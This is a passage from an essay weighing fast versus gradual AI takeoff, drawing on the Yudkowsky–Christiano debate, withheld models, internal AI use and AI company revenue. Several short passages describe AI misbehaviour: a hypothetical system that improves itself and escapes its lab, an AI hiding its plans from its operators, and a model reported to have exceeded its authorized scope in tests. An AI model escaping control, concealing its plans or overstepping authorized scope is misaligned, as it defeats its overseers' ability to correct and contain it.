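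### Bitcoin and its predecessors

Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and 10 percent of its transactions. But Bitcoin did have predecessors, such as e-gold, an online payment service that opened in 1996 and moved about $2 billion a year by the mid-2000s. American prosecutors charged its operators in 2007, and the service collapsed.

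Yudkowsky concluded that a 10 percent better version of e-gold would have been useless because it would have been just as illegal. Someone had to invent a payment system like Bitcoin, with no company behind it for prosecutors to charge.

But e-gold had customers for about ten years before it was prosecuted, and Bitcoin was worth very little at first. In May 2010, more than a year after Bitcoin's launch, a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. Bitcoin outlasted e-gold because it could get past the authorities, but it still took years to become valuable.

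### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky gives more weight to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees than to any of these inventions, because it concerns intelligence itself. He thinks chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of what makes a human brain work, yet they have nowhere near 10 percent of our effect on the world. They can't drive a car even with ten times a human's accident rate, or travel even a tenth of the way to the Moon.

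Christiano again answers that engineers will select for usefulness and evolution did not. The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes the full argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Evolution can't look ahead to the skills that will matter many generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, although a group gains a great deal. Evolution might therefore have passed over simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at science or technology long ago. In an interview, Christiano went further and said that a brain only as smart as a crow's, but designed for science, could conceivably be far better at it than people are.

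Yudkowsky thinks this argument explains away human evolution, the one relevant example, and then goes back to assuming that progress is smooth by default. No species before us had 95 percent of our generality and 10 percent of our impact, and he attributes this to how minds work, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which change from ape to human was decisive. Christiano thinks it was mainly a larger brain with more neurons. He noted that chimpanzees were already exceptionally clever animals and that brain size had been growing faster and faster among both primates and birds. Yudkowsky replied that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours. If a larger brain were enough, elephants should have become intelligent before us, or else large dinosaurs, for which a bigger brain would have been a relatively small burden. He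 thinks hominids had better algorithms, which made extra neurons worth having. Cotra objected that elephants have fewer connections between their neurons than we do.

If Christiano is right about brain size, humans did not cross a threshold by acquiring a missing part, and Yudkowsky agreed that this would make intelligence look less frightening to him. But even if size explains everything, a difference of only about three times in brain size separates chimpanzees, which fish for termites with sticks, from humans, who build rockets. Value would still rise very steeply with quality, and the market argument doesn't work when value rises faster than cost.

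### Ngo's assessment

Ngo divided Christiano's answer into two questions. He gave about a 50 percent chance that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would have made them much better at accumulating culture, and only about a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems.

On the first question, he considered three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave 45 percent to the idea that evolution doesn't select for it directly, which Christiano's argument depends on. He gave 40 percent to the idea that culture is not very useful to animals without other human abilities, and 15 percent to the idea that it is too complex for them to acquire.

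There is some support for a threshold in the usefulness of culture. If each person copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of copies reaches an average of 1/(1 − p) people before somebody gets it wrong, which is the same formula as for neutrons. Raising p from 90 to 95 percent doubles the average chain from 10 people to 20, and raising it to 99 percent gives 100. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore greatly increase what a group retains. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. People may learn to pass on fishing long before they can pass on house-building, so the number of skills in a culture may grow gradually even though each one arrives suddenly.

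On the second question, Ngo doubts that engineers are as different from evolution as Christiano supposes. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Engineers also leave most of the design of a modern AI to an automatic training process, and they can't always specify what they want from it. They may train a system on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope that its skills transfer to other tasks, as happened with GPT-3. An ability that nobody was measuring could then appear suddenly, much as culture did in humans, even though everybody wanted useful AI.

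A reader of Ngo's essay had trouble reconciling Ngo's odds with his conclusion. Those odds give Christiano's answer only a 15 percent chance of being right if it needs a yes to both questions and the questions are independent, yet Ngo had moved only slightly toward expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo explained that he was rebutting a rebuttal of one piece of evidence for the original claim, and that each such step made him less sure he was arguing about what matters.

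Another reader thought he had misread the comparison. This reader argued that evolution was never selecting for culture, so it could not be called bad at producing it. Even clumsy engineers, on this view, would make steady progress if they kept choosing the more useful system. Ngo suggested a thought experiment in which somebody breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that have come closest to building a technological civilization. The reader expected the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than ours was, while Ngo leaned slightly toward thinking it would be about as abrupt.

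He concluded that Christiano's answer is "a plausible consideration, but far from fully convincing". That seems about right, because Christiano shows that the leap from apes to humans need not repeat itself when engineers are aiming at usefulness, but not that it won't.

### Steam engines before locomotives

During the 2021 debate, a reader compared Yudkowsky's picture of AI to a locomotive missing an important part. People can push it at about 1 kilometer an hour, and when somebody fits the missing part, it accelerates to 100. It never travels steadily at 20, because people can't push that hard and a working engine doesn't stay that slow.

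Another reader replied that the real history of steam supports Christiano. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump for draining mines in 1698, but it was too weak and unreliable for most of them. Thomas Newcomen's much better engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine by 1712, though it wasted about 99 percent of the energy in its coal. James Watt's improvements later in the century made steam much cheaper to use. No steam engine moved itself until Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's slow gun carriage of 1769, and the first railway locomotive ran in 1804.

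An engine can't propel itself until it is powerful enough to move its own weight. Pumping has no such threshold because the engine stands still, and a coal mine has plenty of fuel that is hardly worth selling. Newcomen's engine would have been useless on wheels, but it earned money at a coal mine and gave engineers a reason to improve it for most of a century. A locomotive with a part missing is also a weaker version of a locomotive, but nobody would want one, so inventors had no reason to build it.

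Yudkowsky's side can still argue that this history doesn't determine how powerful the first working version of a technology must be. The first nuclear bomb used in war was crude by later standards, but it destroyed a city. The history of steam can't show whether the first general AI will be more like Newcomen's pump or the bomb, because that depends on facts about computing.

### Cars that handle 99 percent of the road

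In September 2021 Yudkowsky said GPT-3 had very few uses because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that does well in 99 percent of situations, which he called "economically almost worthless". Christiano thought GPT-3's main problem was that it was still very dumb, and that its failure to cover every case mattered much less.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic is sound for a driverless car. Suppose a car meets one difficult situation per mile and handles 99 percent of them. It fails about once every 100 miles, or on about one five-mile trip in 20. A company selling 500,000 such trips a week would have about 25,000 failures a week, many of them dangerous.

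A car that fails once in 100 miles can still be a good product if a driver is ready to take over. At the end of 2025, Tesla had about 1.1 million paying customers for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance package that requires drivers to watch the road all the time. Most had bought it outright, but if all of them subscribed at the American price of $99 a month, they would pay Tesla $1.3 billion a year.

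Companies can also choose where a driverless car goes. Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Weekly rides doubled roughly every seven months over that period. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* reports that Waymo operates in 15 American cities and plans to add more than a dozen others.

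These cars still don't handle everything. KSAT's *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026) compared ways to get from the television station in San Antonio to the airport, normally a 15-minute drive. Waymo and Uber each quoted about $24. The Waymo stopped at a corner near the requested spot and took 31 minutes because the company keeps its cars off the city's freeways. Waymo had also suspended the service for a time after one of its cars drove into floodwater. Most of the people KSAT spoke to at the airport would choose a faster human driver at the same price. But Waymo provides half a million paid rides a week, so many other people probably don't mind these limits.

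In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined restricting 99-percent cars to new, fenced cities where they would be the only cars on the road, but he said the real world wouldn't allow anybody to build such cities. Waymo restricts where its cars go in existing cities, without fences. It marks out an area on a map, leaves out the roads its cars can't yet manage, and stops the service when conditions are too bad.

Driverless cars nonetheless had a real threshold, and reaching it was expensive. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and the public could not buy a ride with nobody at the wheel until 2020. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on a rival, Cruise, and gave up on robotaxis in 2024, the year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Even Waymo's 500,000 rides a week would bring in only about $520 million a year at $20 a ride, compared with the $16 billion it raised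 from investors in February 2026. Its cars also do far better than 99 percent on the roads it has chosen. Yudkowsky was therefore roughly right about an unaided car that has to go everywhere, but wrong about the technology's economic value, because companies found ways to sell it before it could do that.

### When a threshold does no harm

Newcomen's coal mine and Waymo's chosen streets are niches where the weak version is good enough. Where there is no such niche, a person can sometimes do what the system can't. Ngo makes this point in a footnote to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. An animal needs every ability its survival depends on, because no other species will make up for the ones it lacks, whereas an AI can be useful without all the abilities a job requires if a human colleague supplies the rest. Programmers already work this way with coding assistants.

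If a job has 20 equally long steps and an AI can do 19 of them, the AI finishes no jobs by itself, so it is worthless alone despite having 95 percent of the required abilities. But if a person does the remaining step and doesn't need to check the others, that person can finish 20 times as many jobs. When the AI does a share s of the steps, each person can finish 1/(1 − s) times as many jobs, which is the same formula as for neutrons. The gain is therefore large well before the AI can work alone.

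Having to check the AI's work reduces the gain. If checking each of the AI's 19 steps takes a person a quarter of the time the step originally took, the job still takes as much human time as 5.75 steps did, and output per person rises to only about three and a half times its original level. If checking takes as long as doing the work, there is no gain. An AI whose mistakes are hard to spot may therefore be worth much less than one whose mistakes are just as frequent but obvious.

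Christiano expects people to be adding only modestly to output by the time AI removes them from a process, so removing them causes no great jump. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor description of how cars replaced horses or how programs replaced people at Go. The formula gives some support to both. A person working with an AI that does 99 percent of the steps can finish 100 times as many jobs as before, so the world would already have changed a great deal. But people's time still limits output until the AI can do every step.

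A human helper can supply a missing part or sustain a process that would otherwise die out, but is less help when the system has to defeat a rival completely. An AI that is hiding its plans from its operators can't ask them to cover its lapses. Yudkowsky's scenarios depend mostly on this kind of threshold, because their decisive effect comes from an AI acting against people, and nobody would pay for a version that almost succeeds.

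## When a weaker version is built but not sold

The market argument also assumes that whoever builds a weaker version will sell it. But laws can prevent sales even when customers are willing to buy, and some owners would rather wait for a better system or keep the weaker one for their own work.

### Houses and vaccines

Yudkowsky expects rules and slow institutions to block most of what weaker versions could do for the economy. In 2021 he wrote that anyone who wants to double world output could open the borders and build houses. The law forbids much of that, and he expects it to forbid AIs from building houses too. He also gives the example of vaccines, which researchers can already design in a day, and he blames bureaucracy for the rest of the wait. If the bureaucracy takes 300 days, an AI that designs the vaccine in an hour shortens the whole process by about 0.3 percent.

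He argued that even flawless machine translation would leave many barriers to trade, migration and hiring in place, because not all of them are about language. He found it very plausible that a world with open borders and no limits on the supply of housing and medicine would double its output before the strong system arrived, though maybe not within four years. In our world, he could imagine a period of two years, or three months, with "strange half-genius systems running around" that still weren't allowed to build a house.

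Christiano argued in 2018 that deployment speeds up as AI improves. People are slow to deploy today's systems and will be fast to deploy very powerful ones, so the systems in between should take an intermediate amount of time. In a later discussion, a reader added that restrictive rules matter when an economy grows by 2 or 3 percent a year, but probably wouldn't at 20 or 30 percent, because some countries would adopt AI and the others would follow once they saw they were falling behind. The reader's argument requires at least one country to allow AI in enough of its economy for others to notice the faster growth.

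### Industries that need no permission

Cotra and Christiano replied more directly in the September 2021 conversations. Cotra pointed out that Google already used machine learning to divide work among its AI chips, and that programmers were starting to use Codex for routine code. She thought huge gains could come entirely from lightly regulated industries that don't deal with the public, such as hardware and software research, manufacturing and shipping logistics. Christiano said everyone would expect housing and health care to be slow, and that they would have little effect on other industries. He was more interested in whether the whole business of making computers would grow explosively, from the mines and solar panels to the chip factories and data centers.

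Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He doubted that ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, but thought he could easily be wrong. He would count AI's help with making chips as a real part of runaway self-improvement if AI could help at every stage and nothing else held production back. In his example, the production of computing power starts at 2.5 percent of world output and quadruples. World output then rises by only 7.5 percent (he said 10), although AI developers get four times as much new computing power.

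Five years later, some companies in the industries on Cotra's list still don't use AI. In *AI #193*, the newsletter writer thezvi relays a story from Ryan Petersen, who runs the freight company Flexport. A large European logistics company told Petersen that it couldn't use AI because of German works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, says he occasionally meets companies among America's hundred largest that have not adopted coding agents at all. By contrast, Cisco plans to have two people rewrite 98 percent of its old code within two years. These are anecdotes, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling coding agents, but they suggest that institutions can slow the adoption of AI even where no regulator has to approve the product.

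Christiano thinks such reluctance would be most dangerous in the AI industry. He told Yudkowsky that a fast takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. The unused ability would accumulate and take effect all at once. But AI companies are among the least likely to refuse such use.

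### A company with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, set out in 2024 to build the strong system without selling anything first. He founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* (2024) covered their 19 June announcement. The company calls itself the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and says its business model insulates the work from short-term commercial pressures.

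Investors were willing to fund this. SSI raised $1 billion within four months, and its total had reached $3 billion by November 2025, when Sutskever gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Nvidia invested in July 2026, after a rare look at the secret research that it had needed before agreeing to the deal. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reported that SSI was worth about $32 billion, though it had no product and had given no public demonstration in two years. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI expects the investment to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months.

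Estimates of SSI's total funding differ a little. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, citing The Economist, puts Nvidia's share at $5 billion and the total at $8 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts the total at $7 billion. Singh also reports that 29 new AI laboratories raised a combined $23 billion over two years, and that fewer than 35 percent of them had released anything commercial. The $23 billion is less than a twentieth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta put into capital spending in the first nine months of 2026.

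Sutskever argued that selling also takes resources away from research. Large developers use much of their computing power to answer customers' requests, and they need salespeople, as well as engineers and researchers to work on product features. He thinks what they have left for research is not much more than what SSI has. Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that OpenAI's spending is spread over many more projects. He accepted that building the best system takes far more computing power than proving that an idea works, so going without revenue should get harder as SSI approaches its goal.

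By then he was less committed to the original plan. When Patel asked whether SSI still meant to go straight for superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He liked staying out of commercial competition, but he said the company might change course because the strong system could take a long time to build and because he saw great value in people seeing powerful AI at work. He said reading an essay about future AI can't compare with watching the AI do something. He now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. Even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and the question was what to release first. He still had no plan for making money and expected the answer to "reveal itself".

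On 26 August 2026, Globes reported that SSI's investors were thought to be pressing for progress toward a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, had said the company would launch its first language model by early the following week. In October, Singh still described SSI's aim in the words of its founding statement and did not mention a launch.

Contrary to the market argument, SSI's investors have put billions into the goal and accepted that there may be nothing to sell on the way. But one such company weakens the argument only slightly. If SSI builds the strong system first, it will release that system into a world that other companies' products have already been changing. SSI's lack of weaker versions would matter only if it were far ahead of everyone else, probably through a method the others had missed.

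### Models that developers hold back

Yudkowsky also described a reason for secrecy unrelated to investors. Suppose a company's AI can design some very powerful technology, but not yet well enough to protect the world from other people's AI. Demonstrating it would attract unwelcome attention and solve nothing, so the operators wait. Companies that held models back in 2026 usually cited safety.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of selling it to everybody. OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra, but only briefly. On 7 August, it warned that the unreleased model might be dangerously good at hacking. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers would get it on 3 September and other paying customers soon afterward, but not people on the free and cheapest plans. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on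 30 September, also with restricted access at first, and thezvi's *AI #190* counted it among the models released by mid-October.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case. OpenAI planned to release it publicly in October but shelved the release because, according to press reports, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI sells the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol instead. Customers can therefore buy a weaker version of Astra, as Christiano would expect, but only the weaker version is on sale because Astra reportedly failed a safety test.

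In October, OpenAI also published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a system it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Mathematicians can use a correct theorem without access to the system that proved it. A company could release drug designs or chip layouts the same way, and a weaker version might then have large effects outside the laboratory without ever being sold.

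Companies can also have a competitive reason to hold a model back. Once it is on sale, rivals can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. According to thezvi, Astra has become the favorite target for fraudulent distillation.

How long a withheld ability stays off the market depends on competitors. If one company holds its model back for a year, but a rival is six months behind and sells immediately, customers wait only six months. If the rival also holds back, they wait longer, so coordination between companies could lengthen the wait. On 31 August, Anthropic called for industry-wide coordination on safety and the pace of development. On 3 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that shared safety standards should be a priority and that OpenAI must be willing to "withhold further scaling" when it isn't confident enough about safety. Withholding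 scaling delays the strong system, so it doesn't widen the gap between what companies have built and what they sell.

### The laboratory as its own best customer

An AI company can profit from a model that nobody else uses. Its computing power is limited, so any it uses to serve customers is unavailable for research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its next system will earn $60 billion a year, and that using the current model for research would finish that system a month sooner. The extra month is worth $5 billion. If customers would have paid $2 billion for the same computing power, the company makes more money by using it for research.

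In 2021, Yudkowsky sketched a story in which DeepMind uses a system internally on a dozen experiments, then sets the next generation to work on improving itself. The excited staff give it ten times as much computing power, debate whether to alert an outsider, and decide not to. The AI eventually escapes without anyone having sold it. Yudkowsky offered this as one possibility among many.

Companies now publish some figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated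 research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. A person still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

The companies reported all of these numbers themselves, and the numbers can't be compared directly because Anthropic measures shares of code and of research work, while OpenAI describes how long a task its system can handle. They also don't measure how much faster the research is going. Suppose engineers used to spend 30 percent of their time writing code and AI now writes 80 percent of it. That frees 24 percent of their time, so they can do about 1.3 times as much. If checking the AI's code takes a third as long as writing it did, the gain falls to about 1.2 times. So a company could truthfully report that AI writes most of its code even if its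 research is only a little faster.

Other evidence suggests a larger effect. The amount of code written at Anthropic is growing exponentially, according to thezvi, and a small team there spent five months building a replacement for GitHub, the usual service for storing and sharing code, to handle it. In early November, thezvi reported that the document Anthropic has to file before selling shares to the public contained a new warning that the company "may imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Many of the risks listed in such filings never happen, but companies have legal reasons not to invent them.

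Christiano himself now expects the effect to be large and to come soon. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano 2026), he predicts much faster progress within the next year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he may know things that outsiders don't, although he was speaking only for himself.

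Internal use is consistent with the premise that builders put weaker versions to use, and with the order of events Christiano described. It gives much less support to the strong conclusion, that the weaker version changes the world nearly as much as the strong system would. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees whose work is worth $1 million each per year, and AI doubles what they produce. The extra $5 billion is about 0.005 percent of world output, far too little to show up in a test based on how fast output doubles. But the laboratory's extra work could make the strong system arrive much sooner. Governments and the public would also lose some of the warning they are supposed to get from a slow takeoff, since they can't test or react to a system they have never seen.

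In 2021 Christiano described the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible. In that scenario, AI can fully replace human researchers even though earlier systems have had no effect on the physical economy, and it improves itself so quickly that the physical effects come only afterward. He called this view unlikely but coherent. It would require AI companies to keep nearly all the benefit in-house, but most of them are also trying to sell their models.

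### How long the gap lasts

Most of the 2026 cases are delays of weeks or months. The first customers got access to Astra just under four weeks after OpenAI's warning about it, and Argon's wider release came about two weeks after its announcement. GPT-6.1 Astra and the mathematics model could still go on sale. SSI has gone more than two years without a product, but nobody outside the company knows whether it has built anything customers would want, so it isn't clearly an example of a weaker version kept off the market.

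The real gaps are longer, because each company had a working model before announcing it. The record also leaves out any model that a company built, used and never mentioned. The evidence therefore suggests that the gap is temporary for products we know about, but it can't rule out a permanent gap for systems that stay secret.

Even a temporary gap can matter if progress speeds up, as Christiano expects once AI takes over its own improvement. Suppose companies always take three months to get a new system from the laboratory to customers. The table compares the best system on sale with the best one inside the laboratory at different rates of progress.

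| AI's output doubles every | Output of the best system on sale, relative to the best internal one |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 84% |
| 6 months | 71% |
| 3 months | 50% |
| 6 weeks | 25% |

In this example, the companies hide nothing and sell each system as promptly as before. If safety testing instead takes six months while output doubles every three months, customers again get a system with a quarter of the output of the best internal one. The companies that test most carefully would then have the largest gap between what they have built and what the public can use.

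## What the sales of language models show

Companies have sold language models since 2020, and the revenue partially tests the market argument. In September 2021, before most of that revenue existed, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to agree on a bet about OpenAI's programming model Codex. Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would make programming much faster before the strong system arrived. He thought Codex was a far better demonstration than anything before it, but still not useful. He guessed its revenue would climb quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double every year.

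Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He thought somebody might talk him into betting on "literally anything else" against Christiano's path. Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would exceed some figure, because a big jump in value would surprise him and a commercial failure wouldn't. They also discussed a bet that Christiano would win if revenue followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it was jumpier, but they never settled how to measure jumpiness. Christiano added that even smooth progress would reach customers in steps, since companies choose when to release things.

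### From GPT-3 to coding agents

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, through an interface that let other companies' programs send the model text and get a continuation back. By March 2021, more than 300 applications used it, for jobs such as searching websites and summarizing customer feedback. It was a small business; according to press reports, OpenAI's entire revenue in 2022 was about $30 million.

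Microsoft's GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, which used Codex to suggest the next few lines as a programmer typed. GitHub started charging $10 a month for it a year later, and by January 2024 Microsoft counted 1.3 million paying subscribers. At that price, they would have paid about $156 million a year.

Later products took on larger pieces of work. Cursor, a code editor from the startup Anysphere, let a model change several files at once. Anthropic's Claude Code, which went on general sale in May 2025, takes a task in plain language, edits the program, runs it and tries to fix whatever goes wrong. OpenAI withdrew its original Codex models in 2023 and reused the name in 2025 for a competing agent. According to their makers, Cursor and Claude Code each passed $1 billion in annualized revenue in November 2025.

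| End of | $10 million, doubling every year | Actual coding products |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $10 million | Copilot, free in preview |
| 2023 | $40 million | Copilot, about $156 million |
| 2025 | $160 million | Cursor and Claude Code, more than $2 billion |

Christiano was right about the order of events. Companies sold a tool that completed lines of code before they sold one that completed whole tasks, and customers paid for both. But revenue grew faster than he forecast. At his rate, coding assistants would not have reached $2 billion a year in revenue until 2029. They reached it about four years after his forecast, which means revenue doubled roughly every six months.

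The comparison depends on reading "Codex" as coding assistants in general. If it means OpenAI's original product, the forecast was wrong in the opposite direction, because OpenAI stopped offering that product after less than two years. The broader reading is fairer, since both men were talking about how the technology would develop.

### Why ChatGPT took off when GPT-3 had not

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". By one estimate, 100 million people were using it two months later. Its model was a refined version of models that OpenAI already sold. GPT-3 had been on sale for more than two years, and versions with extra training to follow instructions had been available since January 2022. Most people had never tried any of them, because they would have had to open a developer account and learn to write text that the model would continue with the answer.

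The jump in revenue surprised OpenAI too. In December 2022, according to press reports, it told investors to expect $200 million in revenue in 2023. It finished that year with an annual run rate of $2 billion, nearly 70 times its revenue for the whole of 2022. Revenue that doubled every year would take about six years to grow that much. Some of the growth came from GPT-4, a considerably better model released in March 2023, but ChatGPT was already popular by then.

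This is the best evidence for Yudkowsky in the commercial record. He had argued that smooth progress in technology usually doesn't have smooth effects on the world, and here a modestly improved model, offered free in a chat window, produced an enormous increase in use. It also resembles Scott Alexander's example of a company that forgets to set up a sales department. Christiano doesn't expect AI companies to miss such easy gains, but OpenAI missed them, and so did Google, which had chatbots that the public could not use.

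But the jump happened early, when the technology was still worth little. Christiano had told Yudkowsky that the size of a jump depends on whether somebody builds the first version before or after it would be "a really really big deal". He expected the first version to come somewhat before, as ChatGPT did. Even after the jump, OpenAI's revenue run rate was about one 50,000th of world output. The episode shows that a company can go most of a year without noticing a better way to sell its own product, and a similar oversight would matter far more with a system that could do most office work.

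### How fast revenue grew

The run rates below come mostly from the companies, which choose when to publish them. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave its figures for 2023 to 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said his company grew from about $100 million to about $1 billion during 2024. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) gives $9 billion for Anthropic at the end of 2025. The latest Anthropic figure is from a company filing with the American securities regulator, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

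| End of | OpenAI | Growth | Anthropic | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | | $0.1 billion | |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 3 times | $1 billion | 10 times |
| 2025 | over $20 billion | 3.3 times | $9 billion | 9 times |
| Latest, 2026 | about $50 billion (November) | 2.5 times in 11 months | about $81 billion (October) | 9 times in 10 months |

OpenAI's latest revenue figure is the least certain. In late September, unnamed sources told reporters that its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that the figure was revised from about $70 billion to $50 billion and attributes part of the change to different accounting. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the figure had not changed in two months and that OpenAI's quarterly performance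 was nearly 20 percent below its projections.

The two companies also count sales differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its cloud sales, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains. The table therefore can't show which company sells more, but it is a better guide to how quickly each has grown.

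Revenue booked over a whole period is a useful check on run rates, which one good month can inflate. Anthropic's October prospectus gives revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.59 billion for 2025, according to *The AI Landscape* (2026). Revenue therefore grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If the last quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion, 11 times the 2025 figure.

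Whether this growth was gradual depends on what one compares it with. The two companies' combined run rate rose from about $2.1 billion at the end of 2023 to about $131 billion in the autumn of 2026. It doubled about six times in just under three years, twice as fast as the yearly doubling Christiano guessed for Codex. His simple model of takeoff also had AI's output roughly doubling each year.

But fast growth can still be smooth, and AI Impacts' way of measuring jumps gives some idea of how smooth this was. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in 2025. It then went from $9 billion to $47 billion in the first five months of 2026, which would have taken nine months at the 2025 rate, putting the company about four months ahead of trend. Over the next five months it grew from $47 billion to $81 billion, which would have taken three months at the 2025 rate. By the end of October, Anthropic was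 therefore two months ahead of its 2025 trend. The jumps that AI Impacts looked for in the history of technology were worth decades or centuries of progress.

Growth has slowed since the spring. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by 132 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 144 percent in the second and 47 percent in the third. OpenAI's rose by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to an unnamed person quoted by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its growth rate could decline, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

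### What the companies spent to earn it

Christiano also predicted that Codex's value would be modest compared with the cost of research. In his view, competition pushes spending up until it uses up most of the available profit.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, and Anthropic lost $567 million on about $17 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for each dollar it took in, and Anthropic about $1.03. Christiano would be surprised by a product that earned far more than the research behind it cost, and neither company has found one.

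These losses don't show that the weaker versions were bad investments, because much of the money goes into developing the next model. A company that stopped developing new models would look far more profitable for a while, but it would then lose its customers to a rival. Investors are paying for systems that don't exist yet, as the market argument predicts, and sales of the current ones cover part of the cost.

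Revenue also leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. *The AI Landscape* reports that Anthropic's existing customers spend roughly nine times as much as they did a year ago. Some may only be experimenting, but customers who increase their spending this much presumably think they are getting something for it. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that if competition keeps prices low, the total benefit could be many times what the AI companies earn.

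### A steady index and a sudden leap

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that can rank models evaluated on different tests. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, and no model has scored far above the trend.

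If rivals keep improving at that average rate, they close a two-point lead in about seven weeks. On a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on 7 September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and it was ahead of both before the end of the month. Leads this short make it costly to keep a profitable model off the market, because a rival will soon be selling something just as good.

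Progress on individual tests can be much more abrupt. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, less than six months after the release. The same standard software connected each model to the games.

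Nothing similar happened to revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters. OpenAI began selling Astra in September, and its run rate was the same at the end of November as at the end of September. OpenAI's aggressive price cuts could have hidden a benefit, and so could the public version of Astra's refusal of advanced hacking requests. Still, a customer who found Astra 100 times more useful than its predecessor would probably have spent more on it.

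A model's score can jump suddenly because a task has many steps and one mistake fails the whole task. Suppose a test task has 20 steps and engineers halve the model's error rate at regular intervals.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Tasks with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| 24% | 0.4% |
| 12% | 8% |
| 6% | 29% |
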